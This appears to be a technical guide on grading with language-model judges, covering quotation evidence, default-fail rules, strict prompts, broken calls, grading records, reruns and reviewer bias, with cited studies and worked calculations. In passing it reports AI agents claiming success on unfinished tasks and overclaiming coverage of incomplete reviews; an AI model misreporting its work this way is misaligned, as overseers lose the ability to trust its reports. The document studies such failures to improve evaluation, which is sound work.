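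Some criteria depend on evidence from several places. To show that a report contradicts itself, a judge has to quote both conflicting statements. To show that an agent fixed a fault and then tested the repair, it has to quote the edit, the test command and the result, in that order. A scheme that permits only one short quotation will make correct verdicts on such criteria look unsupported.

Zhang and colleagues found that this missing evidence was often available. They had a language model search the guideline sections for passages covering the details that the original quotations left out. The model found a genuine passage for 316 of the 345 Opus 5 claims with such gaps, which raised Opus 5's share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. The 85.1% may be too high, because the program checked only that the new passages were genuine, and the same model that found them also judged them sufficient.

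Asking for better evidence at the start helped too. When the researchers asked for a passage that supported every point of the claim, instead of a "short" passage, Opus 5's share of fully supported claims rose to 54.0%. Some of that gain may be ordinary variation between runs, since two repeat runs with the original prompt gave about 43%. Across the 14 models, support for quoted claims rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points. Developers of rubric judges could likewise require a passage for each part of the criterion and allow as many passages as necessary.

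**Qualities of the whole text.** RULERS accepts representative passages, but a judge could also quote the passage that counts most strongly against its verdict. For "is clear to a lay reader", the hardest sentence in the summary is more useful than the easiest. If a reviewer finds the hardest sentence clear, the rest of the wording is probably clear too, though the order of the sentences could still confuse a patient.

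**Images.** A program can't search a photograph for quoted words. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in grading AI agents that operate websites. Its judge first lists what the agent's screenshots show, including colours, icons and layout, then links the claims in the agent's answer to items on the list and decides whether those items support them. In one case, an agent reported that the health site WebMD recognises burnout as a medical condition. The claim had no support because the agent's screenshots showed only a page of loosely related search results.

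The judges agreed with people 89% to 97% of the time when they used the list, compared with 58% to 72% when they worked directly from the screenshots. But any detail the list leaves out is missing from the later steps. Nam and colleagues describe a case in which a product photo supported an agent's answer, but the list had omitted the relevant visual details. Keeping each screenshot beside its description, with the relevant area marked, would let a person catch such omissions.

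## What happens when a criterion fails unless evidence is shown?

A default-fail rule can only turn passes into fails, so it removes false passes and adds false fails. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which mistake the judge makes more often, and researchers have found some judges strongly biased toward passing and others strongly biased toward failing.

### Judges that accept too much

The best case for the rule comes from agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, collected 1,019 runs by such agents on websites, phones and desktop machines. Three people independently labelled each run a success or a failure, and senior reviewers settled the cases on which they disagreed, about a quarter of the total. Then 27 judges read the agent's actions and reasoning, looked at its last five screenshots, and gave one verdict on the whole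 run. These are five of them:

| Judge | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs accepted | Failed runs accepted, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 7.8% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% | 18.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 98.5% |

GPT-5.2 is unusual, because 23 of the 27 judges had a higher error rate on failed runs than on successful ones. Accepting an unfinished task was the most common mistake for every judge and made up two-thirds of all errors. The hard set consists of 284 runs chosen mostly because the human labellers had disagreed about them, with extra failures added on purpose. Its figures therefore don't describe ordinary work, but they do show that some judges offer little protection against failures that look like successes.

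The judges seem to have accepted the agents' accounts of their own work. When Sun and colleagues removed the agents' written thoughts and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing the screenshots altered only 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness. Removing the text also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so the text is useful, but it includes the agents' claims of success.

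A judge following a default-fail rule can still pass a failed run if the agent's own claims count as evidence. If the agent ends the run with "The report has been saved", the judge can quote that sentence, and a program that checks quotations will find it in the transcript. The rule helps only if the judge must instead cite something like a directory listing or a screenshot of the saved file.

The judges' prompt already contained a narrow rule of this kind, which required them to fail an answer, even a correct one, if the agent appeared to have guessed it instead of finding it in the environment. The human labellers followed the same standard. Most judges were still lenient, so one strict rule in a prompt doesn't guarantee strict judging. Sun and colleagues suggest explicitly telling judges to verify that the task was completed, but they didn't test this.

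### Judges that accept too little

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans. The evaluation used 100 research goals, each with ten rubric items. Three machine-learning experts decided whether plans from the original model and the trained one satisfied each item. Three language model judges (GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet) did the same.

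The judges agreed with most experts 89% to 98% of the time when those experts said that a plan failed an item, but only 22% to 49% of the time when they said that it satisfied the item. GPT-5-Thinking was the harshest judge.

GPT-5 was also a judge in *OSReward*, where it accepted 86.8% of successful runs and rejected 87.9% of failed ones. The settings may have differed, but the task and the instructions more likely explain why it was strict in one study and balanced in the other. Whether a file was saved is a matter of fact, whereas nearly every research plan has some weakness, and Goel and colleagues told their judges to look for one. They used seven general guidelines, which included that a plan be specific, well justified and no more expensive than necessary. For each item, the judge listed the guidelines the plan broke, and the item passed only if the list was empty.

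This is the reverse of a default-fail rule, because an item passes unless the judge finds something wrong, but it still produced very strict verdicts. The instructions about what to look for can matter more than the default verdict.

The experts may also have been too generous. Their instructions included the same seven guidelines and told them to fail an item over any relevant weakness, but they generally passed an item if the plan addressed it at all. Some of the judges' apparent false fails could therefore be correct under the written standard. A judge that fails too many items may still be useful for ranking. Goel and colleagues trained their model on the verdicts of a smaller judge that used the same scheme, and experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time.

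A default-fail rule could have corrected very few verdicts here. The published figures imply that experts considered about 78% of the items satisfied in the original model's plans. GPT-5-Thinking passed 2.3% of the rest, so false passes, the only errors even a perfect rule could remove, made up about 0.5% of its verdicts. If the rule also turned a tenth of the judge's correct passes into fails, it would add false fails on about 1.7% of verdicts.

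### How often does the rule help?

Suppose a judge passes 95% of the criteria that submissions satisfy and 30% of those they don't, which makes it about as lenient as GPT-4o was on *OSReward*. The developer then requires a valid quotation for every pass. The judge can supply one for 90% of its correct passes and 40% of its false ones, and the rest become fails. Per 1,000 verdicts, the errors are:

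| | False passes | False fails | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of criteria satisfied, no rule | 120 | 30 | 150 (15%) |
| 60% of criteria satisfied, with the rule | 48 | 87 | 135 (13.5%) |
| 80% of criteria satisfied, no rule | 60 | 40 | 100 (10%) |
| 80% of criteria satisfied, with the rule | 24 | 116 | 140 (14%) |

The two cases use the same judge and rule and differ only in the quality of the submissions. Good submissions meet most criteria, so the judge has few chances to pass a criterion wrongly and many chances to fail one that was met. The rule therefore does more harm as submissions improve.

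More generally, let $p$ be the share of criteria that submissions satisfy. The judge passes a share $a$ of the satisfied criteria and a share $b$ of the unsatisfied ones. The rule keeps a share $r$ of the correct passes and a share $s$ of the false ones. If a false pass costs $c_P$ and a false fail costs $c_F$, the rule reduces the total cost when

$$(1-p)\,b\,(1-s)\,c_P > p\,a\,(1-r)\,c_F$$

The left side is the harm from the false passes the rule removes, and the right side is the harm from the false fails it adds. With the numbers above, and if both errors are equally harmful, the rule helps when submissions satisfy less than about 65% of the criteria. At 80%, it helps only if a false pass is more than 2.1 times as harmful as a false fail, which could easily be the case for a safety check but is unlikely for a student's homework.

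Few developers know all these quantities, but they can run the rule on existing verdicts, read a sample of the passes it would overturn, and count how many were correct. If wrong passes and wrong fails are equally bad, the rule helps when fewer than half of the passes it overturns were correct. In the first case in the table, it overturns 129 passes, of which 57 (44%) were correct. In the second, it overturns 112, of which 76 (68%) were correct. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the threshold is $c_P/(c_P+c_F)$ instead of one half.

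Balanced accuracy rises from 82.5% to about 86.8% in both cases because it doesn't depend on the share of criteria that are actually satisfied. A developer who reports only that figure will believe the rule helped in the second case, even though the rule added 40 mistakes per 1,000 verdicts.

The share of correct passes that survive is the easiest number to improve. A quotation check that fails on formatting differences, as the exact search on TenetBench did, rejects correct passes. If a better check keeps 97% of correct passes in the second case above, instead of 90%, the rule adds about 23 false fails and still removes 36 false passes. It then lowers total error from 10% to 8.7% instead of raising it.

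The trade-off applies to anything that makes a judge stricter. Sun and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to accept fewer failed runs. Its acceptance rate fell from 40.1% to 14.0% for failed runs, but also from 98.9% to 86.6% for successful ones. This was a large improvement on their test set, where 43% of runs succeeded. If those rates held on a set where more than about 68% of runs succeeded, the untrained model would make fewer mistakes.

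### When every criterion must pass

All-must-pass scoring, which already magnifies a judge's mistakes, makes the extra false fails much more expensive. Take the same judge, a rubric with ten criteria, and a perfect submission. If the judge's errors are independent, the submission passes about 60% of the time without the rule. With the quotation rule, the judge passes each satisfied criterion with probability $0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$, and the submission passes with probability

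$$0.855^{10} \approx 0.21$$

A submission that misses one of the ten criteria passes 19% of the time without the rule and about 3% of the time with it. The rule therefore makes a pass more informative. With the rule, a perfect submission is about seven times as likely to pass as one that misses a single criterion, up from about three times without it.

Someone choosing training examples from a large pool might accept that trade-off. The rule would reject most good examples, but the examples it kept would include fewer flawed ones. The same rule would badly distort the results of an agent benchmark that publishes the share of tasks completed, because an agent that did every task perfectly would score 21%.

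Real judges' errors are correlated. A judge that has trouble quoting from one submission, perhaps because the submission is full of tables, will probably have trouble on several criteria. The false fails then fall on fewer submissions, so more of the perfect ones pass. Only a test on real submissions can show how much this helps.

### Telling the judge to withhold credit

Developers can apply a default-fail rule by having a program overturn any pass that lacks valid evidence, as in the calculations above, or by instructing the judge in the prompt to be strict. Strict wording can have unintended effects.

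Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had language models mark two university computing exams that pairs of human graders had already marked. The first was a practical exam in computer vision taken by 570 students. They measured each model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its total and the average of the two human totals. The two humans differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The researchers considered a model unusable if its error was 8 points or more.

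The two versions of the prompt differed in one short passage at the start. The neutral version called the model a strict but fair teaching assistant. The strict version called it harsh and told it to give the lowest defensible mark to any task that was incomplete, buggy or different from the rubric. The strict passage ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

With the strict version, 14 of the 17 open-weight models left the usable range, and larger models were not reliably better at staying within it. Three models effectively stopped grading. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B awarded an average of 0.00 points out of 35, and GLM-4-9B awarded 0.56.

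The harsh tone had little effect. Habibullah and colleagues kept the two sentences about credit and changed the description of the assistant from "harsh" to "strict", "rigorous" or "fair". Across five models, the choice among these three replacements changed the error by about 1 to 2 points, and an assistant described as "fair" still didn't grade when given the same two sentences. The ban on partial credit alone made two of the three models tested this way stop grading.

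One possible reason is that the instruction contradicted the prompt's rubric, which allowed partial marks. Some models appear to have followed both. In two runs that the researchers read by hand, the rationale listed partial credit for 20% and 43% of the submissions marked zero. But the conflict is probably not the whole explanation, because removing the breakdown of partial marks made the collapse worse in all five model families they tried.

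The models also couldn't run the students' code, so they had to judge whether a task "does not run correctly" by reading it. The instruction therefore made credit depend on something they couldn't observe. A model might treat code as broken when it can't confirm that the code works, but the study did not test this explanation.

The second exam, in machine learning, had 1,038 students and about 65 points. The same passage made ten of the 17 models worse and seven better. With the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 had marked too generously, and strictness cancelled some of that error. The more generous a model had been, the more it tended to benefit. Qwen3-Coder-480B, for example, had been giving 9.52 points too many. As in the earlier calculation, added strictness helps a lenient judge but harms one that was already about right.

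The leading closed models moved in the same direction but by less:

| Judge | Error on the vision exam, neutral → strict | Error on the machine-learning exam, neutral → strict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.86 → 2.75 | 3.40 → 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 → 4.43 | 3.54 → 3.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 → 6.90 | 4.30 → 5.11 |

None of them left the usable range, but GPT-5.5's error on the first exam still rose by 82%. Training on human marks from both exams also made five small open models largely insensitive to the wording, and the harsh prompts then changed their error by at most 0.32 points.

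A default-fail rule still allows partial credit if it is applied to each criterion separately. If a student's notebook loads the data correctly and then crashes, the student would get credit for the first step, because the notebook shows evidence for it, and fail the later ones. Under the strict preamble, the student could lose all credit. The exam scores were also graded marks, so the models could lower them to zero, while failing a yes-or-no criterion removes only that criterion's weight.

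The results are still a reason to be careful about putting the rule in a prompt. LangChain's instruction to fail every criterion the judge "cannot positively confirm" is more like the exam preamble than like a program that checks quotations, because it changes how the judge reads the whole submission. Habibullah and colleagues did not test that wording, and it may be harmless. A developer can check by grading the same submissions with and without it. The effect differed between two exams at the same university, so the comparison is worth repeating whenever the judge or the type of submission changes.

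### When a program overturns the judge

Having a program apply the rule avoids these side effects, because the judge reads the submission under a neutral prompt. The program can still discard good verdicts, and a study of automated fact-checking shows how often this can happen.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checking system on 293 claims from three public datasets. The system searched for evidence, gave up to eight passages to a judge (a small Qwen model), and asked whether they supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted with each other, or didn't contain enough information. In the main test, the system nearly always found the right passages because it searched small collections built from the evidence human annotators had used. Any remaining mistakes therefore had to come from a later step.

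The judge also reported which way each passage pointed and how confident it was. A program then applied four rules:

- A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needed at least one passage that the judge itself had marked as pointing that way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A verdict of "supported" also needed the judge to report that the evidence covered everything the claim asserted.
- A verdict of "conflicting" needed passages on both sides, and passages on both sides needed that verdict.
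- If the claim concerned what somebody had said or written, a second call checked that the cited passages established the speaker, the statement and the time.

A verdict that broke a rule became "not enough information". The default here is to abstain rather than fail, but both defaults rest on the idea that a verdict without visible support shouldn't stand.

In the standard configuration, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled as supported or refuted. For 33 of them, the judge had been given the complete evidence. It abstained on 15 of these and reached a definite verdict on the other 18, which the rules then overturned. The search was working almost perfectly, but a developer who saw only the final answers would probably have tried to improve it.

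Some of the overturned verdicts were themselves wrong. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge found a passage that says the holiday honours those contributions, marked it as refuting the claim, and correctly explained that the claim was false. But it then gave "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, the program changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

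In that case, the check correctly found that the verdict contradicted the evidence, but the default then discarded a correct reading of the passage over a one-word slip. The judge might have corrected the slip if the contradiction had been sent back to it.

On AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points to 65.0%. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%. The rules had little chance of helping because only seven of the 100 claims lacked enough evidence. Switching a verdict to "not enough information" could therefore be correct at most seven times. On the other 93 claims, it could only replace one wrong answer with another or make a right answer wrong.

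Pavlíček and colleagues had used these claims while developing the system, so the exact loss may not carry over to new ones. The comparison is still clean because they saved each verdict before and after applying the rules and can calculate what the same replies would have scored without the rules. When they ran the judge again on identical requests, it changed 20 of its 293 verdicts, so a comparison between separate runs would have been harder to interpret.

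### Faults reverse the default

The calculations so far concern criteria that describe something good. On a negative criterion, which describes a fault, a lack of evidence keeps the submission from losing points, as with the patient summary and the change of dose.

The condition for whether the rule helps stays the same if $p$ is now the share of submissions that contain the fault, $c_P$ is the penalty for reporting a fault that isn't there, and $c_F$ is the penalty for missing one that is. Most faults are rare, so $p$ is usually small and the rule looks much better.

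Suppose that 10% of submissions contain a particular fault, and that the judge reports it in 80% of the submissions that have it and 10% of those that don't. Requiring a quotation keeps 90% of the correct reports and 40% of the false ones, as before. Per 1,000 submissions, false alarms fall from 90 to 36 and missed faults rise from 20 to 28, so total errors fall from 110 to 64.

Eight more missed faults may still be too many. If the criterion is about pulling hard on a baby's head during a difficult birth, someone could reasonably decide that one missed fault is worse than seven false alarms, and at that ratio the rule does more harm than good. For a fault like that, it may be better to require the judge to show what it checked before reporting that the fault is absent instead, and to have a person review any submission for which it can't.

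A related difficulty is that the weaknesses Goel and colleagues' judges listed were often absences, and a judge can't quote a justification that the plan never gives. Requiring a quotation for every listed weakness would probably have made those judges more lenient, though not always for good reasons.

Careless wording can also leave the default unclear. If a prompt says that every criterion the judge can't confirm is "failed", and the judge has no evidence about dosage, "failed" could mean either that the judge didn't find the fault or that the summary did badly on this point. The first reading gives the patient summary a score of 1 and the second gives it 0.67. Using "found" and "not found" for negative criteria avoids the ambiguity.

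### Failed submissions, abstentions and broken calls

A strict default can also hide the difference between a bad submission and a bad grading run. If everything other than a supported pass becomes a fail, a timed-out request looks the same as missing work. A grading program can keep the cases apart by recording what happened:

| What happened | What it shows about the submission | What to record |
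|---|---|---|
| The judge found evidence that the criterion is not satisfied | It probably isn't satisfied | A fail, with the evidence |
| The judge searched everything and found no support | Support is missing, or hard to quote | A default fail, marked as one |
| The judge couldn't decide, for example because part of the transcript was missing | Nothing either way | An abstention |
| The call timed out or returned an unreadable reply | Nothing at all | No verdict, after a retry |

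Only the first two are about the submission. Abstentions need a scoring policy, such as the CANNOT_ASSESS settings in *Autorubric*. A broken call needs another attempt. If the call about blinding times out and the program records a fail, the patient summary's score drops from 1 to 0.67 even though no judge has read the sentence about who knew which drug. All-must-pass scoring makes this worse too. If 1% of calls break and each of ten criteria has its own call, about 10% of perfect submissions will fail for that reason alone.

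Researchers who test judges also have to handle broken calls, and their methods differ. Pavlíček and colleagues count a broken call as a wrong answer when they calculate accuracy, and never as an abstention. Calls broke in 262 of the 4,688 tasks in their main comparison. Habibullah and colleagues leave out students whose grading call permanently failed. Sun and colleagues count unscored runs as errors in overall accuracy but omit them when they calculate the shares of successful and failed runs that a judge got right.

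Whether broken replies count as errors or are left out can affect measured accuracy as much as the difference between two judges. If a judge returns 81 correct verdicts, 9 wrong ones and 10 broken replies, its accuracy is 90% without the broken replies and 81% with them. The 90% measures how accurate the judge is when it returns a usable verdict, while the 81% measures how well the whole system works, which is what a buyer cares about. Publishing the number of broken replies lets readers calculate both.

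Leaving out cases where the judge call failed is safe only if calls fail at random. In one part of the exam study, calls to a cheaper Gemini model failed because the prompts were too long, so the students missing from that run were not a random sample. The researchers could compare it fairly with other runs only on students graded in both. The same could happen with agent transcripts, because the longest ones are the most likely to exceed a judge's input limit and, in *OSReward*, are also the most likely to show the agent failing its task.

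Some broken judges still return readable replies. The three models that stopped grading the vision exam still produced a mark for nearly every student, and a program that checked only the format would have accepted all of those marks. A sudden rise in the share of zeros, or a zero for a submission that people have already marked highly, is a better sign that the judge, rather than the students, has failed.

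## What can a reviewer learn from the grading record?

Suppose the patient summary scores 0.67 because it failed the criterion about blinding, and its developer disputes that verdict. How quickly a reviewer can settle the dispute depends on what the grading program saved.

### What to keep

| Item | Entry for the disputed verdict |
|---|---|
| Rubric version and criterion | Version 3, criterion (2): "says the trial was not blinded" |
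| Judge and settings | The exact model version that answered, its settings and the date |
| Exact input | The full prompt, including the summary as the judge received it |
| Raw reply | The judge's unedited output, and whether the program could read it |
| Judge's verdict | Met |
| Quotation | "Both doctors and patients knew who got the drug" |
| Position | None found |
| Rationale | "A trial in which everyone knows the treatment is not blinded." |
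| Check result | No exact match |
| Override | Changed to "unmet" by the default-fail rule |

The rubric needs a version number because its wording may have changed since the verdict. RULERS goes further and stores a hash of its checklist. Even with version numbers, a reviewer can open the wrong text. Docent, Transluce's tool for reviewing agent transcripts, numbers its rubrics, but Transluce says a request that names no version returns the latest one.

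The judge's name can be just as misleading. Rao and Callison-Burch sent their main requests for the decision model Jev to "jev-latest" and did not log which version answered. They logged the version in a separate test that day, so they have a good idea which one it was, but a developer who looks back after six months may not.

The program should also save any settings that the developer left at their defaults. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined safety-testing software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software never set the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, so the provider silently applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on individual borderline items reached about 50%.

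Keeping the judge's raw replies helps a reviewer tell the judge's errors from those of the program that reads them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats auditability as part of a judge's reliability. The paper checks whether the program could read each reply, what the program did when it couldn't, and which verdicts came before the final one.

### One disputed verdict

The reviewer starts with the override because it shows that the judge passed the criterion and the program changed the verdict. She finds the quoted words in the last sentence of the saved input, where bold formatting had kept the program's exact search from matching them.

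She still has to decide whether the sentence satisfies the criterion. It does, because the saved prompt allows a paraphrase, so she restores the pass and the score rises to 1. She should record her correction and her reason as a new entry, leaving the original verdict and the override in place.

If the program had saved only the final "unmet", the reviewer might have blamed the judge and rewritten a prompt that was working. The fault is in the matching program, and she can now search the records for other verdicts it overturned in the same way.

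The quotation made the check quick because the reviewer had to read only nine words closely. If the judge had failed the criterion and written "the summary does not mention blinding", she would have had to read the whole summary to confirm that. This is easy with three sentences but could take hours with an agent transcript.

### Links into long transcripts

Docent, Transluce's transcript-review tool, makes cited evidence easier to find. A developer defines the fields of the judge's reply and can turn on citations for any text field. Transluce explains that the judge must then cite specific parts of the transcript. The web interface turns these citations into links. Transluce no longer recommends writing Docent rubrics by hand. Instead, a plugin writes an analysis plan with "reading steps" that can apply a rubric to one transcript at a time.

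According to NIST, the US standards agency, the UK AI Security Institute built the other tool, Inspect Scout, with Meridian Labs. Scout numbers the messages in a transcript before the judge reads them. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* describes a function that links each label cited in the judge's reply, such as M1, to the original message. The reviewer sees the judge's explanation and can click through to each message it cites.

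A link to a message is less precise than a quotation, because one message may contain hundreds of lines of code. The transcript the reviewer sees may also differ from the one the judge read. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the function that prepares a transcript for the judge leaves out system messages by default, and these usually contain the agent's standing instructions. If an agent broke one of those instructions, a reviewer with the full transcript might think the judge had overlooked an instruction it never received.

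### Rationales and causes

A reviewer can check whether a rationale supports the verdict, but can't assume that it describes how the judge reached the verdict. The judge writes its explanation as it writes any other text, by producing words that fit what came before, and the explanation can fit well even if the verdict came from a general impression. Rao and Callison-Burch, citing Turpin and colleagues (2023), call such explanations post-hoc rationalisations and warn that these explanations can't replace human review.

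The reviewer can test whether the quoted sentence in the patient summary affected the verdict by deleting it and running the judge again. If the judge still passes the summary when it no longer mentions who knew the treatment, the verdict probably depended on something else. She should run both versions several times, because the verdict might change between runs even when the summary stays the same.

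A second model can check whether each of a judge's critiques supports its verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, an auditor model does this using the response, the criterion, the critique and the verdict. This should catch a judge that explains why a response fails and then records a pass. It won't reveal what caused the verdict, and it can miss errors when the critique and verdict are both wrong but consistent with each other.

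### Running the judge again

A rerun tests whether the judge would return the same verdict under the same conditions. The most thorough evidence comes from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). The judges in this study read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. Each judge answered the same prompt three times at temperature 0, which should remove random choice.

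Weng and colleagues then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three human annotators had to confirm. Some versions changed the grammar or vocabulary, and others moved the exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the front. They also compared a strict policy with a lenient one, a difference that should change some verdicts.

| Judge | Identical runs that disagreed | Added by all rewording | Added by moving exceptions | Verdicts that differed between strict and lenient policies |
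|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 2.7 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 6.4 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 9.1 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 6.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

The first column gives the share of pairs of identical runs that disagreed. The next two give how much more often a verdict changed when the policy was reworded. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changes happened without any rewording, but a reader who didn't have the first column would have thought it very sensitive to wording. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge, was no more likely to change its verdict when the policy was reworded, but it was still among the least repeatable.

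The lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, while moving the exceptions added at most 9.1 points. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. More worryingly, between 18% and 43% of all the verdict changes they observed were on cases with a clear answer, under a policy whose meaning hadn't changed. They treat this range as an upper bound, because moving an exception might change its emphasis. Without the rewrites that moved exceptions, the range was 15% to 34%.

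*JudgeSense* (2026) also compared the effect of rewording with each judge's agreement with itself. Across 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by far the most on the task that used ordered scores.

How consistently a judge repeats its verdicts depends heavily on the task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 runs in which an agent had not finished its review. It decided whether the agent had admitted this, failed to mention it, or claimed to have covered everything. It judged each run eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the rest involved the subtle distinction between failing to mention a gap and claiming there was none.

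Judges' verdicts are less repeatable when they choose between two good answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of deliberately similar answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. The judge gave the same verdict every time for about a third of the pairs, but for 28% of them, more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from the majority.

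Much of the instability seems to come from borderline cases. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran Jev five times, every verdict that changed belonged to a case where Jev's average probability of "met" was between 0.4 and 0.6. A few reruns are therefore an easy way to find verdicts that a person needs to check.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the problem. In Tamba's tests, one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when the model had to choose the most likely word at every step. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer the setting.

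A total can stay stable while individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a judge compared a model's answers with a baseline's, and an unchanged rerun altered the outcome on 105 prompts, about a fifth of the set. The total barely moved because 56 changes favoured the model and 49 favoured the baseline. Such changes are less likely to cancel out when a result rests on few verdicts. One finding in *Thumb on the scale* (2026) rested on 15 rulings, and it changed in all four judge set-ups that the researchers reran.

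The prompt for a rerun should leave out the old verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that an earlier score can compromise a judge's independence, much as an initial number pulls people's estimates towards it.

### Errors that survive a rerun

A judge can also be wrong in the same way every time. Weng and colleagues describe an agent that correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge called the agent's behaviour unsafe in every identical run, then called it safe once the policy listed its exceptions first. Refusing an illegal request sounds safe, so the judge seems to have been consistently wrong until that change, though Weng and colleagues present the switch as a failure.

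Finding such errors requires changing the judge's input or comparing its verdicts with human ones. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and left the conversations and responses unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdicts, but the judge kept its original verdict in 83.2% of one set of pairs and 67.8% of another. Rerunning the original prompts would not have revealed this problem. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them and the researchers describe only a qualitative manual check.

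A reviewer can group the corrected verdicts in the grading record by criterion, type of submission and judge version to see where they cluster. If most of the corrections concern text in tables, for instance, the problem is probably not specific to one criterion.

### Which verdicts to read

A reviewer who checks only the quoted passes, which are the easiest verdicts to review, will miss every false fail. They will also miss some false passes, because a genuine quotation can look convincing until the reviewer reads a contradictory passage that the judge overlooked.

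A better plan is to sample randomly from each group of verdicts. Suppose a developer has 1,000 verdicts on positive criteria. The judge passed 700 with a valid quotation, the program overturned another 50 passes, and the judge failed the remaining 250. Reviewers read 100 of the passes with valid quotations, all 50 overturned passes and 100 of the fails. They read the complete submission for every fail in the sample and for at least some of the passes.

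| Group | Verdicts | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted passes | 700 | 100 | 5 | 35 |
| Overturned passes | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Fails | 250 | 100 | 20 | 50 |

The estimated total is 105 errors, or 10.5% of the verdicts. A developer who had reviewed only the quoted passes would have reported a 5% error rate and missed the group with the most errors. The estimates are rough, since finding 20 errors in 100 fails is compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 29%.

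For negative criteria, reviewers should sample "found" and "not found" verdicts separately, because usually only "found" verdicts come with a quotation. Reviewers need large samples to catch rare faults. Even if they find no missed faults in 100 "not found" verdicts, the judge could still be missing a fault in about 3% of such cases.

Reviewers can also read verdicts that changed in a rerun or that someone disputed. They should keep these out of the estimate, because cases chosen for looking doubtful will contain more errors than usual.

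### Reviewers who have already seen the verdict

All these estimates assume the reviewers notice errors. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) warns of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people approve a model's labels without examining them. It cites experiments in which assessors who saw a model's answer first were significantly more likely to agree with it, even when it was demonstrably wrong, and adds that tiredness and repetition make this worse.

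One way to test reviewers is to plant some wrong labels and see whether they catch them. The result can also be used to correct the error count. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her detection rate is about 60%, so finding 15 real errors suggests that her sample contains about 25. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

Pointing reviewers to the evidence can make them less critical. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) studied "highlighted chain of thought", in which a model marks the important facts in a question and the places in its answer that use them. They asked 63 students to decide whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with up to two minutes for each. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the answers with highlights, and the other saw them without.

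| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers that students judged correct | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students judged wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights saved time, but students accepted 45% of the wrong answers, up from 28%. The evidence for this harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit on correct answers. If the groups were about equal in size and the published spreads are standard deviations across students, the harm is about 2.6 standard errors and the benefit about 0.9.

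Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights should still improve reviewers' overall accuracy because models are usually right. On their figures, this holds when more than about 75% of the answers are correct. But overall accuracy is a poor measure for an audit, which is meant to find errors. With 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, reviewers with highlights would approve about 51 more correct answers but miss about 17 more wrong ones. A judge's quotation might have a similar effect, though the students were checking answers to questions, not verdicts on a rubric.

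Earlier experiments suggest debate as one way to make quoted evidence less one-sided. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about a text they couldn't read. They relied on arguments from language models, with quotations that a program had checked against the text. Either two models argued for different answers (a "debate"), or one model argued for a single answer, which might be wrong (a "consultancy").

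The judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Optimising the consultants for persuasion helped them more when they argued for the wrong answer. A grading record is more like a consultancy than a debate, because one model presents the evidence for its own verdict. Also asking that model for the best passage against its verdict might give reviewers some of the benefit of a debate, but the experiment did not test rubric judges.

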